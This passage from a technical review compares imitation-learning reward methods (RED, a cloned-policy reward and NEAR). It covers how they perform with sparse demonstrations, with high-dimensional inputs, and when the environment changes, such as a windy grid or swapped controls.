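| Few demonstrations | Good driving from one demonstration, but mixed evidence elsewhere | Can work with one, if the reward keeps learning | Worse than a discriminator with one clip |
| Large inputs | Doubts about large learned representations | Good on a robot hand, poor on a humanoid | Good on a humanoid with enough clips |
| Changed environment | Not tested | Policies tested in a windy grid | Not tested |

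The evidence on RED and small datasets conflicts. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that RED performs worse when expert data are sparse. The driving result may look better because one drive, recorded 20 times per second, contains many states, and because every policy in that test was first trained by behavioral cloning. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that RED may also perform poorly if the first policy is far from the expert, or if its input is a large representation from a learned model of the environment. It proposes estimating the agent's distribution as well as the expert's, which encourages exploration early in training.

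Watson and colleagues' method matched or beat behavioral cloning on a robot hand with 27 dimensions. It struggled on a humanoid with a 376-dimensional state, even with 200 demonstrations, because the initial cloned policy was poor. It solved a difficult assembly task when given the state directly, but failed to learn the task from images. The researchers recommend passing fewer than about 20 numbers to the periodic layer, since distances become less meaningful in higher dimensions.

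The researchers also tested trained policies in a grid where wind pushed the agent off course. In a version with one goal and one forbidden state, the expert scored 0.052, their policy 0.044 and the clone 0.002. But a policy trained on a simple classifier's reward also scored 0.044. Because they did not train new agents in the windy grid, the test measures how robust the policies are and doesn't show whether the reward still works after the environment changes.

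These rewards may fail when the environment changes. If the controls are swapped in the row of states from A to E, a reward for the expert's actions makes the agent press "right" at A and bump into the wall forever. RED and the cloned-policy reward both score actions, so they can fail this way. NEAR scores transitions without actions, so it would still reward the move from A to B. But if an obstacle forced the agent to take a new route, all three methods would score a safe detour and a dangerous one as equally unfamiliar.
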